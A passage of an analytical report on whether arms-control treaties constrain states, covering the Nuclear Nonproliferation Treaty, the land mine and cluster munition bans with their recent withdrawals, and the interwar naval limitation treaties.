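In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine do today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* seeks to explain why the number is so far below Kennedy's warning when dozens of states have the money and skill to build a bomb.

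But Kennedy's warning is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, because forecasts of the period were often too high. In 1957 American intelligence listed ten leading candidates to build nuclear weapons, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and expected Sweden to produce its first weapons in about 1961. None of the three ever built any, and Sweden had largely given up the idea before the treaty existed.

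In the 25 years before the treaty took effect in 1970, six states acquired nuclear weapons, including Israel, which probably had its first by 1967. In the 56 years since, four more have: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The rate fell from about one every four years to one every 14, even though the technology became easier to get. South Africa later dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

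But the slowdown may have begun too early for the treaty to explain it. Potter cites research by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt showing that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities started to fall after 1960. Müller and Schmidt partly credit a shift in opinion that began with an Irish resolution at the United Nations in 1961. Jacques Hymans, whom Potter also discusses, thinks few leaders have ever wanted the bomb. He argues that if the treaty had been holding back many governments, far more states would have armed before it existed.

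### Members that cheated

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and later ran a secret weapons programme. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere on the same site. Inspectors with much stronger powers uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to build a bomb from about 36 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that the IAEA was already monitoring. According to CSIS, some experts think Iraq was less than a year from a test.

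Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. It now also looked for material and buildings that states had left out. In 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and more than 130 countries have since brought it into force. But the protocol is voluntary, so inspectors have weaker powers in states that refuse it.

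Libya, a member since 1975, bought centrifuge designs and parts from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted to Italy. Muammar Gaddafi renounced Libya's nuclear weapons programme that December and let the IAEA verify its removal. In Syria, the IAEA missed a reactor at Al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007.

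CSIS lists five members that secretly broke the treaty: Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and Iran. Inspectors were the first to discover the cheating only in North Korea. Intelligence agencies, exiles or a war exposed the others. This supports the objector's view that a careful cheat can evade routine inspection. But inspectors found out a great deal once they knew where to look, and a programme secret enough to evade them is usually also slow. Libya, for example, spent years buying equipment but never produced enriched uranium with its centrifuges.

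### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. Within months, samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing the resulting waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave.

North Korea suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the treaty with one day left to run. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty on a single day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.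 It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

The treaty gave warning 13 years before North Korea's test. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, China did not want the regime to collapse, and other governments found no acceptable way to make North Korea stop. Kutchesfahani doubts that, even with the full notice, the Security Council could have stopped it without further sanctions, and perhaps not without war. Iklé's question of what happens after detection is the right one to ask here. The treaty probably still delayed the bomb, because without the inspections there would have been no dispute in 1993 and perhaps no eight-year freeze.

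### Iran after the strikes

Iran's case began much like North Korea's, but two of its adversaries used force. Exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, and IAEA reports from 2003 described a large hidden programme. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in exchange for close inspection and limits on enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then far exceeded the limits.

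On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Because inspectors had been measuring Iran's stock, the world knew that at the time of the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer.

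Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran later let inspectors visit undamaged sites, such as its power reactor at Bushehr, but kept them away from the bombed ones and stopped reporting on the material there. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). It was the board's first referral to the council in 20 years (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the council.

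Iran blames the attacks for the breach. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Iran had shut inspectors out because of American and Israeli aggression, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

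Members of Iran's parliament want to leave the treaty, and they submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By November they were also debating whether to change Iran's nuclear doctrine. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the head of the parliament's security committee, said that members were ready to pass a withdrawal law as an emergency measure but needed a decision from Iran's top leadership. Baghaei said the same day that the treaty still applied to Iran as long as it remained a member. The Israeli news site NEWSru carried both statements. A few days earlier, it had reported that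 the head of the IAEA did not know where Iran's uranium was or what state it was in.

Both sides in the argument over treaties can cite Iran. It enriched far more uranium than any civilian programme of its size needed and hid parts of its work while remaining a member of the treaty. But it has had the means to make a bomb for many years and, as far as anyone outside knows, has not made one. This is probably partly because it feared that inspectors would detect a final rush to build one.

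The strikes damaged Iran's plants, but inspectors also lost track of the uranium. That loss matters more than the damage if Iran decides to build a weapon in secret, as Iraq tried to do. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put many more people and much more money into a hidden programme. Other governments can also see that Israel attacked Iran a day after an IAEA finding, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, has not been attacked. An inspected state may conclude that cooperating helps its enemies choose targets. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq.

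### The 2026 review conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and decisions need consensus. The latest conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a paragraph saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the paragraph, while Iran refused to accept it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

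Flatoff and Kimball also say that a paragraph on North Korea's weapons was dropped from the draft, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to cut their own arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on both the Iran war and this resistance to disarmament.

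The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous". It has no legal effect, because members' obligations and the inspections continue without a final document. No state left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. The greater risk is that members without nuclear weapons will stop believing that the five that have them intend to keep their side of the bargain. Members without the weapons can do little to enforce it except leave, and the next conference is not until 2031.

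### Would members have held back anyway?

Nearly all of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have kept their promise. Some scholars had argued that states usually comply with treaties, and that punishment is therefore rarely needed. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance may be high because most treaties demand little beyond what states would do anyway, and warned against reading much into high compliance rates.

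They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger benefits but makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement. High compliance with a shallow treaty is therefore no evidence that states would keep a deep one without the threat of punishment.

The NPT requires much more of some members than of others. It requires nothing of a small island state with no reactors. For Iraq, North Korea and Iran, it was an obstacle to nuclear weapons that their governments badly wanted or wanted to keep within reach, and those are the states where compliance broke down. The compliance rate across some 185 members is therefore nearly meaningless. The treaty should be judged by how states behaved when they had the ability to build a bomb and some reason to want one.

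Jana von Stein identified a related problem in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). A treaty constrains states if joining changes their behaviour. It screens them if the states that join would have behaved that way anyway. Von Stein's evidence came from the International Monetary Fund, whose members can formally accept a duty not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that states that accepted the duty restricted payments less. Von Stein argued that these states already differed from the others before accepting it, and found a much smaller effect after allowing for this. Researchers who used statistical matching on the same question again found a significant effect, close in size to Simmons's.

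An invented example shows how misleading screening can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted, and that 76 of the uninterested states and ten of the tempted ones join a treaty. The treaty has no effect, so three in ten tempted states pursue a bomb whether or not they have joined. Three of the 86 members then pursue one, or 3.5%, compared with three of the 14 outsiders, or 21%. Outsiders are about six times as likely to pursue one only because tempted states were less likely to join.

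Real states did sort themselves this way. Potter describes a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar of when states joined the treaty between 1968 and 2000. States with few enemies, or with little ability to build a bomb, joined quickly, while those with more to give up took longer.

### Comparing like with like

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the best attempt to deal with this problem. They reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies. Six had found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies disagreed partly because scholars date secret weapons programmes differently, and because so few states have ever sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two countries can change a result.

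Fuhrmann and Lupu used data from 1970 to 2000 and treated each country in each year as a separate case. They first estimated how ready each country was to join the NPT, using its record with other international treaties and its security and economic circumstances. They then used a method called matching, pairing cases that looked alike except that one country was a member that year and the other was not. In the invented example, matching would compare tempted members only with tempted outsiders. Three in ten of each group pursue a bomb, so the false effect disappears. Any difference that remains after matching is more likely to come from the treaty.

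A difference remained in the matched data. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a state outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for an otherwise similar member. Members were also less likely to acquire a weapon.

Matching works only if researchers can measure the relevant differences between states. Nobody can directly observe how much a government wants a bomb, and a government that wants one has reason to hide it. A record of joining other treaties is an imperfect substitute, since India has joined a great many and still refused this one. If tempted states stayed out for reasons that the data do not show, some of the gap between 6.65% and 1.14% reflects which states joined rather than the treaty's effect on them. Members also have more reason than outsiders to conceal a weapons programme, so historians may have missed more of the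 members' programmes.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the finding, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite strong. A somewhat weaker one could still mean that the treaty's effect was much smaller than estimated. CSIS doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because governments did not join the treaty at random. The result makes it hard to argue that the treaty did nothing, but the sixfold difference should be treated more as an upper limit than as a measurement of the treaty's effect.

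Philipp Bleek's findings, also in Potter's review, suggest that the treaty may matter most after a state has started a weapons programme. Signing made no difference to whether states started one, but members that had done so were less likely to finish. Inspections and export controls would produce that pattern, since they slow a programme and give other governments time to interfere. Bleek's results partly conflict with those of Fuhrmann and Lupu, who did find an effect on whether states pursue weapons at all.

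### Protection by an ally

Many of the states that could most easily have built a nuclear bomb had an ally that already had one. The United States promised to defend Japan, South Korea and most of Western Europe, which reduced their need for nuclear weapons of their own. If these guarantees explain why those states didn't build the bomb, the treaty recorded a decision they had made for other reasons.

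The political scientist Etel Solingen doubts both explanations. In the nine countries she studied, most decisions to go without nuclear weapons came before the decision to ratify the treaty, as in Japan. Guarantees did not reliably prevent weapons programmes either. American and Soviet commitments to Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and North Korea did not persuade those states to forgo nuclear weapons, while Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil did so without a guarantee. Solingen puts more weight on whether a country's rulers depended on foreign trade and investment. Potter finds the evidence against guarantees interesting but not conclusive, and thinks Solingen and Hymans studied too few countries to rule out a modest effect from the treaty.

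South Korea shows why the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of American pressure. In the early 1970s it began a weapons programme and tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to reconsider its support, including its military protection. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and cancelled the purchase early the next year. American pressure was the main cause, but it worked partly through the treaty, which gave the United States a clear demand to make and inspectors to check that South Korea complied. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but continued its weapons work until the United States forced it to stop in 1988.

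Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and joined the treaty in 1994. Potter's own research found that the treaty was a secondary factor in Ukraine's decision, behind its need for foreign money and technology. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine written security assurances at the time, and Russia has since invaded it twice. The next government that considers giving up nuclear weapons will probably want more than such assurances.

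Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that the NPT began as a form of collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. China's first nuclear test in 1964 had surprised both. Each preferred a world with few nuclear powers and could discipline its own allies, so they agreed on rules and enforced them together. CSIS objects that collusion cannot fully explain the treaty, because it survived the end of the Cold War. France and China joined in 1992, Argentina and Brazil followed, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

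Even so, enforcement has always depended on the major powers. As *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* makes clear, the IAEA can report a violation, but only states and the Security Council can punish one. In 2006 Russia and China let Iran's case go to the Security Council and then voted for sanctions. In September 2026 they voted against the referral and joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis.

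## Pressure on states outside the treaty: land mines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. The NPT's members included great powers that could enforce it. The Mine Ban Treaty lacks such members, because the United States, Russia and China never joined, and it has no inspectorate. If it has restrained states that never joined, it must have done so by making these mines harder to trade and store, or more embarrassing to use.

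Supporters of a land mine ban chose to go ahead without the great powers. In the mid-1990s governments discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose consensus rule lets any state block a decision, and agreed on only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states by inviting governments back 14 months later to sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997.

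Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted 166 members and 31 states outside. Five members have since left and Lebanon has joined, leaving 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Ninety-four members have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine are more than 15 years past their deadlines for doing so.

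### How a ban could reach states that never joined

When a state joins the treaty, exporters lose a customer. If losing customers restrains holdouts, their legal sales should fall and stay low, and they did. For most of the past 25 years, Landmine Monitor found little beyond a small illicit trade, and holdouts including China, India, Pakistan and South Korea announced limits on their exports. But the American export ban dates from 1992 and Israel's from 1994, before the treaty existed. Public revulsion at mines probably helped produce both these bans and the treaty. A closed market also does little to restrain a government that makes its own mines, as Russia and Myanmar do.

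Investors and customers can put pressure on manufacturers in states outside the treaty. In 2002 Norway's state pension fund excluded ST Engineering, a Singaporean arms maker, from its investments because it produced anti-personnel mines. In 2015 the company announced that it no longer made mines or cluster munitions, and the fund lifted the exclusion the next year. Singapore has still not joined the treaty. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them, saying that orders had fallen and that the political climate had made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

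This pressure works best on private companies with foreign shareholders. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped producing them, but The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel has since signed a three-year contract to supply them to the United States. The new producer belongs to the Israeli government.

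More than 50 countries once made land mines, and 41 of them had stopped by 2020, according to Amnesty International USA. Only four of the 41 (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) were outside the treaty, so most of the countries that stopped were members doing what they had promised. In 2025 Landmine Monitor listed 12 producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines.

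Allies can refuse to host a weapon or let it cross their territory. Until the recent withdrawals from the mine ban, the United States was the only NATO country outside it, so its allies were well placed to apply this pressure. Their objections led it to give up some storage sites but not the weapons themselves. Around 2000 it removed its mines from Italy, Norway and Spain, and in 2010 it removed cluster munitions from Britain. Germany and Japan, however, considered mines on American bases outside their control and let them stay. American cluster shells later passed through Germany on their way to Ukraine.

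A holdout may also avoid a weapon because using it would damage its reputation. This effect is the hardest to prove. Proof would require a case where the weapon was militarily useful, the government held back, and its officials gave reputation as the reason. Protests are weaker evidence because a government can protest without giving anything up. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) notes that Israel and Cambodia, both outside the treaty on cluster munitions, complained when they believed enemies had used the weapon against them. Israel had fired huge numbers of them into Lebanon in 2006. Its complaint about Iran shows that it expected the accusation to hurt Iran, but Iran was not deterred. In *Iran Unlawful Cluster Munition Strikes on Israel* (2026), Human Rights Watch reported that Iran had repeatedly fired cluster munitions at Israel since 28 February 2026, killing at least four civilians.

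### American policy without membership

Of the states that stayed outside the treaty, the United States changed its conduct the most. President Clinton refused to sign in 1997 because the other governments would not exempt South Korea's border or the anti-personnel mines that American forces scatter together with anti-tank mines. But the United States made no more anti-personnel mines after that year. In 2004 President Bush promised to give up "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous until cleared, by the end of 2010, but not mines that destroy themselves. In 2014 President Obama ruled out using anti-personnel mines anywhere except Korea.

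After that, policy changed with each president. In January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled Obama's restriction, which the White House said could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". President Biden restored the restriction in June 2022 (Kimball and Gordaneer, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*, 2022). In November 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty, and approved a second shipment 12 days after the first, according to the Stimson Center. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the restriction again.

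Hegseth's memorandum (Department of War, 2025) sets no geographic limits on mines, lets senior commanders authorise them, and stops the destruction of usable stocks. But it still forbids persistent mines and requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days. It ties these limits to a 1996 protocol to the CCW, which the United States has joined, though the American standard is stricter in some respects. The protocol is much weaker than the Ottawa ban, but the American policy associated with it has lasted through several changes of president, while the limits that followed the Ottawa ban more closely have not.

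The United States has also used very few anti-personnel mines. Just Security reported that when Obama's policy came out in 2014, the government disclosed that it had used only "a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002" since 1991. This is weaker evidence of stigma than it looks, because American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq were mostly attacking or patrolling among civilians, and minefields would have got in their way. The treaty's supporters cannot point to a battle in which the United States wanted to use mines and held back.

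The war with Iran came closer to a test. In March 2026 American aircraft appear to have scattered anti-tank mines near Shiraz, according to CBS News. The dispensers often also carry anti-personnel mines, and American policy allowed them by then, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no sign of any in the photographs. Commanders may have left them out because of the stigma, or because they were trying to stop vehicles. A few photographs also can't show what the aircraft dropped elsewhere.

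### Casualties, clearance money and wars

People often judge the treaty by the number of casualties. Landmine Monitor recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other unexploded weapons in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The number rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere, and was 7,073 in 2020 and 5,544 in 2021. The figures for the four years since, taken from successive editions, depend heavily on two countries.

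| Year | World | Myanmar | Syria | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,710 | 545 | 834 | 3,331 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 1,003 | 933 | 3,821 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 2,029 | 1,015 | 3,235 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,891 | 1,602 | 3,436 |

Casualties worldwide rose by 47% in three years, but almost all of the increase came from Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents lay mines. In Syria, people returning home after Assad's fall are setting off old mines, as Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, one of the report's authors, explained in the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). *Landmines: New Use, Production Undermine Ban Treaty* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, links the 2025 total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. This explanation fits the casualties in Myanmar much better than those in Syria.

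So the recent rise is weak evidence of whether members keep their promises, but it does show that the treaty gives little protection to people living among armies that never accepted it. The treaty also does little about armed groups, which build their own mines. In 2024 these improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties, compared with 1,540 from factory-made anti-personnel mines.

The earlier fall in casualties is just as hard to credit to the treaty alone. Wars ended in Angola, Bosnia and Mozambique, and donors paid to clear the mines. In 2024 spending on clearance, help for victims and related work was $1.07 billion, and the United States was among the three largest donors despite not being a member. Some of the money goes to countries outside the treaty, such as Laos. The treaty deserves some credit for the money that goes to members, because its clearance deadlines give poor members a reason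 to ask for help and give donors a specific goal to fund. But funding can fall without any change in the treaty. The United States froze its funding in early 2025, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) says that the cuts reduced clearance capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. If casualties rise there, the cuts will be a more likely cause than any weakness in the ban.

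The destruction of stocks is easier to credit to the treaty, because few governments destroy an entire class of weapon without a commitment to do so. Clearance teams destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that rate, they would need nearly 480 years to destroy as many mines as members have destroyed from their stocks. However, armies would have scrapped some of the stockpiled mines anyway as they aged, and would never have laid many of the others.

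The best single measure of the treaty's effect on outsiders is how many governments still lay mines. Around 2000, more than a dozen did. In the 2010s, at most a handful did. In 2024 and 2025, Landmine Monitor reported heavy use by Myanmar and Russia and some border use by Iran and North Korea. There were also increasing signs that Ukraine was using mines, and Thailand accused Cambodia of using them, which Cambodia denied. The long decline is consistent with stigma, but also with the small number of wars between regular armies in that period. Mine use became widespread again when Russia began such a war.

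### The cluster munitions convention

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and then lie on the ground like mines. In November 2006 the members of the CCW could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

Wan and colleagues describe four ways the Oslo Process differed from the CCW. Governments committed to the goal before negotiating, set a deadline, allowed voting, and included campaign groups in the talks. The voting rule mattered most because it removed each state's veto, even though the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, adopted the text without a vote. Ninety-four states signed that December, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in 2010.

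Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States stayed out of the ban on cluster munitions. The negotiators accepted this, but they worried about losing America's allies too, so they allowed members to fight alongside states that use the weapons. British forces had used cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq, and the government wanted to keep some of them. Britain could have blocked the ban if the Dublin talks had required consensus. Instead, it came under pressure during the talks and agreed to give up all its cluster munitions, and it later destroyed about 39 million of the small bombs they contained.

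Leaving the great powers out may also have kept more old cluster munitions in arsenals. In 2011 the United States and other holdouts supported a weaker agreement in the CCW that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, mostly members or supporters of the Oslo convention, used the consensus rule to block it because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions respectable. But the agreement would have removed many old weapons from countries that have never accepted the full ban, and some of the cluster munitions fired in Ukraine were old Soviet stock.

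The convention now has 112 members, and 42 of them have destroyed the stocks they declared, according to DanChurchAid (2026). No member has used cluster munitions since joining. UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that all ten countries that used them in the convention's first 15 years were non-members. This is partly the screening that von Stein described, because countries that expected to use cluster munitions had good reason not to join. But it can't all be screening, since Britain gave up weapons it had recently used and wanted to keep.

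For a time the United States also moved closer to the ban. It last used cluster munitions in its own operations in 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026), and its last manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. Russia used cluster munitions from the start of its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine used them too. Neither country had joined the treaty. In July 2023, when ordinary artillery shells were running short, Biden agreed to send American cluster munitions to Ukraine. By October 2024 the United States had announced at least seven such transfers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025).

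The stigma made Biden hesitate for months and added conditions to the transfer, but he approved it because Ukraine needed shells. Ukraine promised not to fire the cluster shells into Russia or at cities, and to record where it used them. Britain and Canada said they remained opposed to the weapon, but went no further. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), 927 of the 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025 were in Ukraine.

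The United States has gone further since then. According to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026), the Pentagon reportedly agreed to pay at least $210 million for new Israeli cluster shells, and in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Stigma seems to have restrained the United States while its wars were small and other weapons were adequate.

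### Mines return to Russia's borders

Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, some of them by drone. In 2023 its minefields helped stop Ukraine's counter-offensive. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of the weapon creates "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown sharply, and their forces needed the freedom to use any weapon that might help. Finland followed in April, also citing Russia. All five gave the required six months' notice. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history.

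Finland plans to acquire a million mines (Overton 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*), about as many as it destroyed to comply with the treaty. Poland intends to make mines again, lay them along its eastern border and perhaps export them to Ukraine, according to Common Dreams.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a member that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but the next month Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty during the war. Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful, and Canada, the UN and legal experts have also said the treaty does not allow it. Ukraine had already accepted American mines. This report counts Ukraine as a party in open violation, unlike its neighbours,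 which withdrew lawfully.

Lithuania, the only one of the five that had joined the cluster munitions convention, had left it on 6 March 2025. No other country has ever left. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, but its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out weapons that Russia uses. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Other members responded more mildly to the mine withdrawals and to Ukraine's suspension, and Landmine Monitor described their public reaction as "relatively muted". Governments that wanted to help Ukraine and its neighbours were reluctant to shame them.

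### Which states the reversal proves right

Mines are most useful to a country that expects an invasion, and they are useful whether or not the invader has them too. With poison gas, by contrast, each side could hope that its own restraint would keep the other from using it. Finland would have had a military use for mines even if Russia had joined the treaty and complied with it. A country that is likely to be invaded therefore gives up a good deal by joining the treaty, while other members give up very little.

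The objection is right about members that fear an invasion by a stronger neighbour. Under the treaty, Ukraine had to either give up a useful defence or break its word. The harm was limited, because Ukraine had destroyed only about half of its Soviet-era stock of more than six million mines, and it could legally use anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. But soldiers can remove anti-vehicle mines by hand, so armies lay anti-personnel mines among them to prevent this.

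Finland, Poland and the Baltic states were luckier, because they had time to leave the treaty before any attack. They had already destroyed their mines, though, and will have to pay for new ones. Their withdrawals count against Ford's expectation that scrupulous democracies would keep a ban even to their own disadvantage. All five left, without breaking any rule, within a year of deciding that the ban endangered them.

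A border with an armed holdout is not enough to make a member leave. Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty and criticised Finland's decision. Its border is only about 200 kilometres long, in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300. Norway also helped create both bans, whereas Finland and Poland did not join the mine treaty until 2012. Bangladesh has stayed in although Myanmar's army lays mines near the border between the two countries. Lebanon joined after the five announced they would leave, although its neighbour Israel is a holdout that has invaded it several times. Lebanon has a lot of mined land and could use help clearing it, and its army could hardly count on minefields to stop an Israeli invasion.

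No other member has followed the five so far, and a general collapse seems unlikely because most of the remaining 162 do not share the fear that drove the five out. But the withdrawals could revive the mine trade beyond those five countries. For years, a company that wanted to make anti-personnel mines had almost no lawful customers in Europe. Finland's order and Poland's factories would give manufacturers a reason to return to the business, and once they have production lines, they will want buyers abroad.

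## Clauses for rivals that stay out or leave: naval limits between the wars

Finland and its neighbours had to keep the whole mine ban or leave it, because the treaty had no middle option for a member whose enemy went on laying mines. By 1936, members of the naval treaties between the world wars had agreed on limits that would rise if an outsider exceeded them, so a member could respond without leaving or cheating.

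### Five navies and a ratio

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were each building or planning battleships more powerful than any then afloat. The navy took about a third of Japan's government spending, and the US Congress was reluctant to keep paying for the American programme. In February 1922 the three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start building new capital ships for ten years.

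A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this construction pause to the end of 1936 and limited smaller warships in the three largest navies. The figures below, in tons, come from the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922) and NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
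|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no limit | no limit |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no limit | no limit |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no limit | no limit |
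| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no limit | no limit |

According to Walsh's *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (1944), the United States destroyed 30 ships under the 1922 treaty. Eleven were capital ships still under construction, and 15 were obsolete battleships. Britain and Japan also scrapped old ships and cancelled new ones, including four British battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each. The 1930 treaty removed nine more capital ships from the battle fleets: five British, three American and one Japanese. Each country could keep one of these for training if it removed much of the armour and some of the guns. Japan kept the *Hiei* and rebuilt it as a battleship in the late 1930s.

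The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the navies were soon competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. David Walsh, the senator who wrote the 1944 history, complained about this in 1930. By the start of 1929 Japan had begun or funded 125 warships of all types, France 119, Italy 82, Britain 74 and the United States 11. The 1930 treaty ended this competition among the three largest navies, but Japan agreed only in return for better terms, which gave it about 70% of the American tonnage in smaller cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

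### Ships heavier than declared

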